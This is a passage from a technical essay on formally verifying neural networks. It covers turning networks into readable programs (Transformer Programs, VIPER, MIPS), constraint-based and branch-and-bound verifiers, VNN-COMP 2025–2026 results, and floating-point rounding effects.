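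The VNN-COMP programs are good evidence for the second change. Network verifiers had already settled these properties in exact arithmetic, while the average software verifier solved at most 3% of them. For some properties, network verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons. A software verifier would first have to recognise the layers in the C code, but decompilers already recover layers from machine code, which is harder.

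Rounding is the main obstacle. Limits that hold in exact arithmetic may fail in the C program, so the adapted procedures would have to widen them to cover every rounding error, and would prove less as a result. Manino and colleagues also cite indications that verification in exact arithmetic is fundamentally easier. If so, part of the gap would remain however good the procedures became. Adapting them would still be worthwhile for small networks in devices, where a single proof could cover the network, its rounding and the code around it. But this is still only a plan, and anyone who needs a proof about a network with thousands of neurons has to use a network verifier and accept a proof about exact arithmetic.

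## Can a network be made into a program that people can read and check?

The C code that an exporter generates is as hard to understand as the weights inside it. A more ambitious translation would produce a program with meaningful variables, recognisable steps and few enough branches for a person to follow or a verifier to check. Researchers have tried three ways to get such a program: restricting networks during training so that each part corresponds to a few lines of code, training simpler programs to imitate finished networks, and working out which algorithm a network has learned in order to write it as a new program.

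### Networks designed to convert into code

Language models use a type of network called a transformer, which processes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols). Components called attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and small feed-forward networks process the information at each position. In an ordinary transformer, all these components read from and add to the same long list of numbers, so it is hard to trace what information one component passed to another.

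Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted the transformer's design to remove this ambiguity. Each component of a Transformer Program writes its result to its own variable and reads from only a few others. One type of attention head follows a matching rule, such as "if this token is a 4, find another 4", and copies a value from the closest match, while a second type counts the matches. Each feed-forward network acts as a lookup table, which has 64 rows if there are two inputs that can each take eight values. Finally, a classifier uses learned weights to score every possible answer and picks the one with the highest score.

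Such a network is hard to train because training normally works through many small adjustments, and there is no small step between reading one variable and reading another. Friedman and colleagues therefore let each component start with a weighted mixture of its options. They then gradually lower a setting called the temperature until one option has nearly all the weight. The finished network can be converted mechanically into Python, and a programmer can step through the code with an ordinary debugger.

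On five of seven small tasks, such as sorting and reversing a sequence, these programs got more than 99% of the output tokens right. The sequences had at most 8 or 16 tokens. Accuracy fell with longer sequences and more symbols, and in the hardest setting ordinary transformers scored more than 50 percentage points higher. Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many of these tasks, so they attribute the failures mainly to the training procedure.

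The programs were also not easy to read. One that sorted sequences had about 300 lines and relied on a collection of heuristics that a programmer would not use to sort a list. For example, one attention head searched the input for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, and finding that number made it a more likely output.

### Perfect test scores and wrong programs

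The extracted code is short and discrete, so people can check whether it is correct. For *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 of these models on nine tasks. Earlier evaluations had scored each output token separately. Lee and colleagues also scored complete answers, because one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. They then changed the training for some tasks, mostly by adding examples of the kinds that had caused errors, and searched the resulting programs for wrong answers.

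| Task | Tokens correct at first | Whole answers correct at first | Whole answers correct in the end | Errors found in the final search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | no |
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | no |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100.00% | no |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | yes |
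| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | yes |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | yes |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | yes |

These are the best models for each task, and typical ones did worse. The final figure for frequency ranking isn't directly comparable with the first, because it was measured on a different mix of test inputs and on the network before its choices became fully discrete.

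The histogram task shows why a perfect test score does not prove a program correct. For each value in the input, the program must output how often that value occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. One program answered every sampled test correctly. Lee and colleagues then used a tool that turns the program and the definition of the task into constraints for the constraint solver Z3, which searches for an input with a wrong answer. They found that the program fails when the input is seven copies of the number 4. It counts all seven correctly but outputs 6 at every position, because the training data had no example with the answer 7 and so 7 was missing from the classifier's list of possible answers.

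Random tests were unlikely to reveal this failure. With six possible values, there are 279,936 sequences of length seven, and only six of them repeat a single value throughout. Once the failure was known, reading the code was enough to explain it.

A second histogram model, with the same architecture, failed on 42 inputs, all containing a value that appeared six or seven times. The missing label can't explain all of these failures, because 6 was on the list of labels. Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and retrained the whole model five times from different random starting points. They tested each of the five networks on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values and found no errors. For these inputs, the test is as good as a proof, but it doesn't cover sequences of eight values.

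Running every input was also more practical than using the solver. The double histogram task is to count the distinct values that occur as often as the current one. Z3 took about 100 minutes to check a program for this task on all 46,656 sequences of six values. For sequences of seven, it had not finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 of them. A solver would be most useful on sets of inputs too large to run one by one, but here Z3 did not finish on a set small enough to run in full.

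The other tasks were harder to repair. Retraining the sorting model about 30 times produced only one model that sorted every permitted input correctly. The best reversal program got 99.79% of its test answers correct but still turned 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3.

Some errors arise when the mixtures used in training become single choices. On addition, one network reached 90.50% accuracy partway through training, while it was still using mixtures. The Python program that Lee and colleagues extracted from the same network got 14.16% of the answers right. Continuing training until the choices had sharpened raised this to 56.12%, still far below the peak. The network had come to depend on blending several variables, and no single variable contained the same information.

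### Does readable code explain its errors?

In frequency ranking, the program must list the distinct values in its input from most to least common. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but one program gave 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position and found that the program had correctly counted four 4s. The classifier then misused that count, lowering the score for 3 by 8.58 but the score for 4 by only 1.45. Without this step, 3 would have narrowly scored highest.

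Getting such a precise explanation from the weights of an ordinary network would be much harder. But Lee and colleagues explained individual mistakes without recovering the full algorithm. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and many of its results feed into later steps. A retrained program made a different mistake on the same input, outputting 4, 1, 1. In *Position Paper*, Juliano (2019) warned that incomprehensible source code would be just another opaque model, and these programs come close to that.

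### Copying a controller into a decision tree

Transformer Programs need a special architecture from the start, but imitation works with almost any trained network because it only needs the network's answers. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) applied imitation to controllers, which are networks that observe the state of a system and choose an action. Its method, VIPER, produces a decision tree. Each branching point compares one number with a threshold, for example to check whether the ball is more than 12 units from the left wall, and each endpoint names an action.

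A simple way to train the tree would be to record the network at work and fit a tree to the recording. But the tree will make small mistakes, which lead to states the network never visited, and the recording contains no advice for those. VIPER therefore works in rounds:

1. It runs the current controller, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and records the states it reaches.
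2. It labels each state with the action the network would have chosen, and adds these examples to all the earlier ones.
3. It draws a new training set from the examples, picking the states where a mistake would be costly more often.
4. It fits a tree to this set with a standard algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that performed best.

The third step requires an estimate of how costly a mistake would be. Let V(s) be the total reward the network can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) the reward if the controller first takes action a and the network continues from there. The weight of the state is

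V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

the difference between following the network and making the worst possible move. Suppose the network expects a reward of 200. If the ball is far away and the worst move would still lead to 195, the weight is 5. If the ball is about to reach the bottom and the worst move leads to 20, the weight is 180. The tree can then use its limited number of branches where they matter. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older method without these weights needed 7,967.

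Bastani and colleagues could not prove that this tree always wins, because they had no exact description of how Atari Pong moves the ball. They wrote a simpler version of the game in which the ball bounces off the top and both sides, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played it perfectly in tests.

To prove that the controller never loses, it is enough to show that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within a fixed number of steps. The same argument then applies from the new position, so the game can go on forever. Between bounces the ball moves in a straight line, and the tree only compares numbers with thresholds, so the claim becomes a set of linear inequalities that Z3 can check.

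Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a node that chooses a safer action in that situation or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, Z3 proved that the controller never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

### When does a proof about the copy cover the network?

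The original network did not have the fault that Z3 found in the tree. Bastani and colleagues point out that it might have had others, and they had no way of knowing. So the tree's fault was not evidence of a fault in the network, and the proof about the repaired tree does not show that the network is safe.

A proof about a surrogate applies to the software in use only if engineers replace the network with the surrogate, or if someone has bounded the difference between the two on every relevant input. In the second case, suppose the network f and the surrogate g never differ by more than η on those inputs. If g never exceeds c, then f never exceeds c + η. For example, if a surrogate of the network for |x1 − x2| never outputs more than 1 and never differs from the network by more than 0.05, then the network never outputs more than 1.05. This guarantee is slightly weaker than Property A.

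Close agreement on most inputs isn't enough. The earlier program that caps the example network's output at 0.99 agrees with the network on 99.99% of the square, but the remaining 0.01% contains every violation of Property B.

When the output is a choice such as "left" or "right", the surrogate's output can't differ from the network's by only a small amount. The surrogate therefore has to make the same choice on every relevant input, or the property has to hold wherever the choices differ. The theory behind VIPER guarantees neither. It bounds the average reward that an idealised version of the method loses compared with the network, but a policy with a good average can still fail disastrously in rare cases.

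Bounding the difference between the network and the surrogate on every input requires analysing the network itself, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. The analysis could still be worthwhile if engineers had many properties to prove and had to make the comparison only once. It is usually simpler to deploy the surrogate in the network's place, which is what Bastani and colleagues intended. The network is then used only to train the tree, and its faults matter only if the tree has reproduced them.

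### Recovering the algorithm

A network that has learned an exact procedure, such as addition, may contain a simple algorithm in a form that is hard to recognize. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for such algorithms with a method called MIPS. The paper used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and store information from earlier items in a few numbers called the hidden state.

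MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly in tests. Many sets of weights compute the same function, so it then converts the weights into a simpler equivalent set and rounds any within 0.01 of a whole number.

It then examines the hidden states. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, which encoded two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. For tasks with whole numbers, the states lie on a regular grid. For example, if a state took the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps would all be multiples of 1.5, and the values would stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2.

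Once each state has an exact meaning, the network is equivalent to a finite automaton whose steps can be listed in tables. MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces each table and puts the formulas into a Python loop. For binary addition, this produced the method taught in schools, which adds digit by digit and carries a 1 where necessary.

One of the tasks was to output the distance between each number and the one before it. With clearer variable names, the program that MIPS produced is:

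```python
def distances(numbers):
    previous, current = 100, 100
    results = []
    for x in numbers:
        previous = current
        current = x + 100
        results.append(abs(current - previous))
    return results
```

The network had stored every number with 100 added to it, but the added 100s cancel when the program subtracts one number from the other. Unlike the C version of the example network, this code shows directly that it computes a distance.

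Some of the programs are less clear. To add up the last five numbers, MIPS produced a program that updates five variables with formulas such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. The program is correct, but a reader would have to do some algebra to see why.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Language models have improved a great deal since, so we can infer little about current ones from this comparison. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on almost half of the networks that had learned their tasks. In some cases the clusters were too blurred for MIPS to assign the right whole numbers. In others, such as finding the most common value in a list, the network stored information in continuous quantities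 that did not form clusters.

Michaud and colleagues then translated the addition program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds correctly. They describe the proof as covering any binary numbers, but their published code accepts only ten-bit numbers. There are about a million pairs of such numbers, so one could also run the original network on all of them. That would check the network itself, while the Dafny proof covers only the program. The advantage of the proof is that the same argument should extend to much longer numbers, where trying every pair is impossible.

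### From recurrent networks to transformers

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a restricted transformer. As in a Transformer Program, each component has its own variables, but the variables can hold any real number. Attention heads only copy values from one position to another. Small networks with two inputs do the arithmetic, and a search program looks for a formula that fits each one.

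On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, Zhang and colleagues' extracted programs reached 100% accuracy on 20, while MIPS solved 21. Their method's advantage was on five further tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle, such as modelling a swinging object that gradually slows down. Both methods failed on dividing binary numbers by three, motion in a magnetic field, and checking whether brackets balance. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules don't fit their set of formulas, such as recognising palindromes.

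The fitted programs are approximate, although their formulas look exact. One extracted program decides whether exactly one of two bits is 1 by multiplying and adding numbers such as −0.41 and 3.57. Simplifying and rounding turns this into x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right for bits. That formula is easy to verify, but a proof about it would not cover the network, because Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between program and network on test data and did not bound it for all inputs.

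### How much accuracy does a small program cost?

The restrictions and the imitation can both reduce performance. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. The loss is small, but the tree is too large for people to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER in general because people can't work through a deep tree themselves, even though one can always list the comparisons that led to a decision.

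A program can be too large for people to read but still easy for a verifier to check, and for safety the check matters more. Bastani and colleagues took five states and computed how far each could change before the 769-node Pong tree chose a different action, which took less than three seconds per state. Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the same states for a comparable network, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Network verifiers have become much faster since 2018, so the gap is probably smaller now.

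Many control tasks may also need only a small program. In the cart-pole task, where a controller has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, a decision tree with a single comparison and two possible actions earned a perfect score. Citing earlier work, Bastani and colleagues explain that networks often do better than simpler models because they are easier to train, even when a simpler model could represent an equally good solution. The trees could perhaps be even smaller, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

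I find this argument convincing for controllers that receive a few meaningful measurements.

The evidence comes from simple simulations, and the proofs are also limited. The cart-pole proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a simplified, linear description of the motion.

The argument is much weaker for tasks that begin with raw data. The Atari tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, which other software had extracted from the screen image. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a description of the system in such terms anyway. In a car, a small tree might well decide when to brake from a pedestrian's distance and speed. But a network would still have to find the pedestrian in the camera image, and a proof about the tree would assume that the network's measurements were correct.

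## Can properties be proved on the network itself?

To check the network that finds the pedestrian, engineers have to analyse the network itself. A ReLU network is already a formal model, because each weighted sum is a linear equation and each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases. Network verifiers work on these equations directly, without a C translation or a simpler copy of the network. Most methods in Urban and Miné's 2021 review of the field relied on constraint solving, optimisation or abstract interpretation. The strongest tools now combine all three.

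### Writing the network as constraints

In the example network, let z = x1 − x2. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so z lies between −1 and 1. The whole network then becomes four constraints:

- z = x1 − x2
- either z ≥ 0 and h1 = z, or z ≤ 0 and h1 = 0
- either z ≤ 0 and h2 = −z, or z ≥ 0 and h2 = 0
- y = h1 + h2

To check Property A, a solver searches for numbers that satisfy both the existing constraints and the property's negation, y > 1. If no such numbers exist, the property is true. For Property B, the negation is y > 0.99, and the solver finds a counterexample.

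Some solvers accept "either-or" constraints as they stand. Optimisation software needs a further variable d, a switch that must be 0 or 1:

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z, h1 ≤ d, h1 ≤ z + 1 − d

The second and fourth conditions force h1 to equal z when d = 1, and the first and third force it to equal 0 when d = 0. The 1 in the last two conditions comes from the limits on z, so a tool needs the upper and lower limits of each sum before it can write the conditions.

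### Why no method is fast on every network

If someone claims that a counterexample exists and says which case applies at each ReLU, the claim is easy to check, because only linear inequalities remain and computers solve those quickly. The hard part is finding the right combination of cases. Computer scientists call such problems, whose solutions are easy to check given the right hint, NP.

Finding the combination can be as hard as any problem in NP. One of the hardest is 3-SAT, the puzzle of deciding whether any assignment of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition becomes one neuron, as in the puzzle networks of the C benchmark. For example, "p or q or not r" becomes ReLU(r − p − q). The neurons' outputs add up to zero exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle.

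Inputs such as p = q = r = 0.5 would also give zero without solving the puzzle. Two more neurons per variable rule them out by computing ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. A tool that quickly settled every property of every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which no known method does. Problems in NP that are at least as hard as every other problem in NP are called NP-complete.

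The VNN-COMP competition includes 100 puzzles of this type. Their encoding draws on a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues that introduced the verifier Reluplex, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). NP-completeness describes the worst case, and these puzzles are far from it. Four tools settled all 100 puzzles in 2026, which had up to 100 variables. In the C benchmark, ESBMC had solved no puzzle with more than eight variables.

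### Three ways to prove Property A

As before, interval analysis gives only y ≤ 2, because it doesn't account for the fact that both neurons depend on the same z and can't both be large.

A better analysis encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). This gives

h1 ≤ (z + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − z)/2.

Adding the two cancels z and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property. For a sum with lower limit l < 0 and upper limit u > 0, the line is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The optimisation version gives the same line if the solver may set the switch d to any fraction between 0 and 1. Analysts call this a linear relaxation because it replaces a yes-or-no choice with a looser condition that is easy to solve.

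The third way is to split on the sign of z, as symbolic execution did with the C program. The output is z in the first half and −z in the second, and neither exceeds 1.

Property B shows the difference between the last two methods. The relaxation gives y ≤ 1, which neither proves nor refutes y ≤ 0.99. After the split, the first half has the exact formula y = x1 − x2, which reaches its maximum of 1 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so the property is false. Relaxation alone is sound but incomplete. Splitting until every ReLU has a fixed case is both sound and complete, though it may take 2ⁿ splits.

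### Branch and bound

Practical tools relax first and split only where they have to. Consider another small network,

c = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 0.5),

which outputs 0 for negative z, copies z up to 0.5, and stays at 0.5 from there on. The task is to prove c ≤ 0.5 for z between −1 and 1.

Intervals give c ≤ 1. For the relaxation, the second neuron needs a lower limit, because the network subtracts it. Any line α(z − 0.5) with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. The best slope is 0.5, and it gives

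c ≤ (z + 1)/2 − 0.5(z − 0.5) = 0.75,

which is closer but still not enough.

We now split on the sign of z. If z ≤ 0, both neurons output 0, so c = 0. If z ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs z, and a lower bound of slope 1 on the second gives c ≤ z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5. This completes the proof with one split and no case analysis of the second ReLU.

In branch and bound, a verifier first calculates bounds on the network's output for the whole set of inputs. If these prove the property, it stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, usually at a ReLU whose sum can still be positive or negative, and calculates tighter bounds for each half. It discards every part on which the property is proved and keeps splitting the rest until no parts remain, it finds a counterexample or it runs out of time.

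α,β-CROWN, the most successful of these tools, gets its name from two refinements. The α refers to adjustable slopes like the one above, which the tool tunes automatically to tighten the bounds. The β refers to a way of feeding the outcome of each split, such as z ≥ 0, into the calculation of the bounds. The tool passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer, and this suits graphics processors, the chips on which engineers also train networks.

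It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for every real input but not for every point the relaxation allows. In the network for |x1 − x2|, give the two ReLUs the switches d1 and d2. They never both need to be 1, so we can add d1 + d2 ≤ 1. Since h1 ≤ d1 and h2 ≤ d2, it follows that y ≤ 1. Another tool, NeuralSAT, uses a related idea from solvers for logical puzzles. When a combination of cases proves impossible, it records the conflict so that it can skip similar combinations later.

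The tool SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, entered it in 2026 as a baseline that searches for counterexamples and then tries bounds with adjustable slopes, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Some of that gap exists because several benchmarks deliberately leave out properties that simple bounds can prove.

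### Splitting one query among several computers

A tool can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. In the example, it can cut the square of possible inputs into quarters. If x1 and x2 are both in the lower half of their range, or both in the upper half, z lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Each neuron then outputs at most 0.5, so y ≤ 1. In the other two quarters, one neuron always outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. Plain intervals therefore prove Property A on every quarter, although they failed on the whole square.

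The quarters don't depend on each other, so four computers could check one each. The 2020 paper by Haoze Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier is about running checks in parallel.

Halving the range of every input works well when there are few inputs. Five inputs give 32 boxes, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and would give 2³⁰⁷². The tool PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

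### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system described earlier, has become the standard test for network verifiers. Its 45 networks are small, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers, and engineers could state the requirements precisely. Each network's five outputs are scores for five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

The competition uses ten properties. The first four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 questions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per question. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for all but a handful and 25 seconds for one of the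 hardest.

Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a modern graphics processor. Most of it must come from better methods, because no computer could work through the 2³⁰⁰ combinations that 300 ReLUs allow. Good bounds show that many ReLUs have only one possible case in the region under study, and one proof can then cover a huge number of combinations. Even so, SuperSimple, which uses bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

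Going by the order of the published results, three of the 45 networks violate Property 3, the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The counterexamples give exact distances, angles and speeds at which this happens. An aviation engineer would have to judge whether those networks are at fault or the rule is too strict for the situations they handle.

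### How far have the tools come?

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a ranking of seven tools. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, and an extended track had nine more that fewer teams had voted for. Each benchmark instance is one property of one network with a time limit. α,β-CROWN won by settling 2,575 instances in the regular track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples to 1,082.

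The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the instances, or 94%. Its developers, led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, had already won four years in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*).

Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. It beat verifiers that research groups had developed over many years, although it drew on techniques those groups had published.

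The 94% figure applies to the competition's benchmarks, not to all the properties engineers might care about. The participants vote on which benchmarks count, and the winning team proposed seven of the 24. Proposers must also set time limits that keep each benchmark within a fixed total time, so questions that would take days rarely appear.

The range of properties is growing, however. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. One type of property requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 instances. The 2026 competition also adopted a new version of its property file format, which lets a property refer to more than one network. Engineers could use it to state that a network and its surrogate never differ by more than η.

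### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The results for α,β-CROWN in 2026 do not follow the size of the networks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
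| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The tool answered every question about VGG16 but left more than a third of the questions about the vision transformers unanswered, even though VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer.

One reason is the set of inputs. In the network for |x1 − x2|, if both inputs vary by at most 0.01 around (0.7, 0.2), then z lies between 0.48 and 0.52, both ReLUs have a fixed case, and even intervals give the exact range of y. The same variation around (0.5, 0.5) leaves both ReLUs undecided. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's sums can change only slightly, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change.

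A network's architecture also affects how hard it is to verify. Vision transformers, which apply the attention mechanism of language models to images, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and they use exponentials and division. These operations are curved, so splitting never reduces them to an exact linear formula, as it does with ReLU. The proposed vision transformers have only two or three layers, which makes the task easier, and they label only about 60% of images correctly.

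The comparison is also uneven because the proposers chose the transformer questions only from those that a simple bound method could not prove. They allowed 100 seconds for each, while the VGG16 questions had an average of 20 minutes. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This result needs an independent check, because ACT made mistakes on other benchmarks and, under the rules, a claimed proof counts unless another tool produces a counterexample.

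Some alterations make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University wrote a program that takes ReLUs that have only one possible case and replaces them with groups of undecided ReLUs that produce the same output. On the resulting benchmark, which mixes altered and original networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 instances, but NNV, another established tool, settled fewer than half.

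Engineers can also make a network easier to verify through training. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that takes interval bounds into account, so that the finished network has tighter bounds. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. For small photographs in ten categories, he obtained these results:

| Allowed change per colour value (scale of 0 to 255) | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Not settled |
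|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for larger changes left fewer images unsettled, although the regions were larger, but they misclassified more than 40% of unaltered images. In the first two rows, the wide network has the lower proved score but may be the more robust of the two. If every unsettled image were robust, the wide network would score 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. A ranking by proved robustness therefore partly measures how well the verifier works on each network.

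### A malware classifier

One computer-security benchmark contains three networks that classify malware, each with about 4,000 inputs and between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 121 of the 150 instances and refuted the other 29. SuperSimple settled 149 without splitting, so these instances were easy by current standards.

The size of these networks is encouraging, since they are large enough to be useful. The security value of the 121 proofs is less clear, because neither competition report describes the property that was proved. If it is local robustness, as in most classifier benchmarks, a proof covers only input changes below a set size. Malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small. They can add unused data or rearrange the code as long as the program still works, which may change thousands of input values at once. A useful property would have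 to cover every change that leaves the program's behavior intact, which is much harder to write as a range for each input.

The 29 refutations are easier to use because each comes with an input on which the classifier violates the property. The classifier's developers could add these inputs to the training data.

### What the proofs leave out

Most of these proofs cover a small region around a chosen input. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by at most one step on a scale of 255. A second photograph of the same object, taken a moment later, will almost certainly differ by more than that somewhere, so the proof does not apply to it. The region around one image makes up less than one part in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ of all possible inputs, though this fraction overstates the problem because most of those inputs are meaningless noise.

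Regions based on physical changes can be just as small. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 instances and proved 93 of them.

For text, even choosing the region is difficult. The safeNLP benchmark uses small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's proposers generated variations of a sentence with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A proof establishes that the classifier is right everywhere in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. α,β-CROWN proved 418 properties and refuted 662, so the classifiers often failed even inside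 the boxes. These results cover only the small classifiers, and the language model that produces the numbers remains unverified.

Proofs about every possible input exist for networks with few inputs. The networks in cersyve, a control engineering benchmark, have two to six inputs that describe the state of a machine. Each network combines a controller, a model of how the machine moves, and a certificate that marks some states as safe. The property to prove is that a machine in a safe state never leaves the safe states, and it must hold across the entire range of states. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The proofs apply to the real machine only as far as the model describes it accurately. No comparable proof is possible for a pedestrian detector because there is no formula for "pedestrian".

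## Does a proof about a network hold for the software that runs?

Most network verifiers prove properties in exact arithmetic, so their proofs don't automatically hold for software that rounds its results. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but they matter when an output lies very close to the limit set by the property, or when someone has designed the network to exploit rounding.

### Why the order of addition matters

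According to Manino and colleagues, the main machine-learning libraries store numbers in a 32-bit format by default. This format gives about seven decimal digits of precision, and the order of additions can change the last digits.

A neuron with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and ten weights of 0.1 adds 0.1 ten times when every input is 1. A program that adds one term at a time gets 1.00000012, while a program that adds the terms in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, gets exactly 1. The exact sum is 1.00000001, because the stored weight is slightly larger than 0.1. The property that the neuron's output never exceeds 1.00000005 therefore holds in exact arithmetic and in the program that adds in pairs, but fails in the program that adds one term at a time.

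Engineers rarely choose this order. Manino and colleagues point out that fast methods for computing convolutions rearrange the arithmetic, so outputs vary with the optimisations in use. Some hardware also uses shorter number formats. In BFloat16, a 16-bit format from Google, the gap between neighbouring numbers from 0.5 to 1 is about 0.004, which is 65,536 times the gap in the 32-bit format.

Property A of the example network still holds after rounding. The exact value of x1 − x2 is at most 1, and the format can represent 1, so rounding to the nearest number can't give a result above 1. The C program therefore also satisfies y ≤ 1.

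### A function that should never decrease

Some networks use the function SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1) in place of S-shaped functions that take more computation. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but Manino and colleagues give an example where the 32-bit version does. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at about x = 15.00000286.

The fault starts with the addition. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000095 apart, a distance I'll call one step. Between 16 and 32, they are two steps apart. The larger input is three steps above 15, so adding 1 should give 16 plus three steps, which is halfway between two 32-bit numbers. Under the standard rule for ties, the sum rounds up to 16 plus four steps. The denominator has then grown by four steps and the numerator by only three, which makes the fraction smaller.

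The nearby inputs show how irregular the result is:

| Input | Denominator after rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.93750000 |
| 15 + 1 step | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15 + 2 steps | 16 + 2 steps | 0.93750000 |
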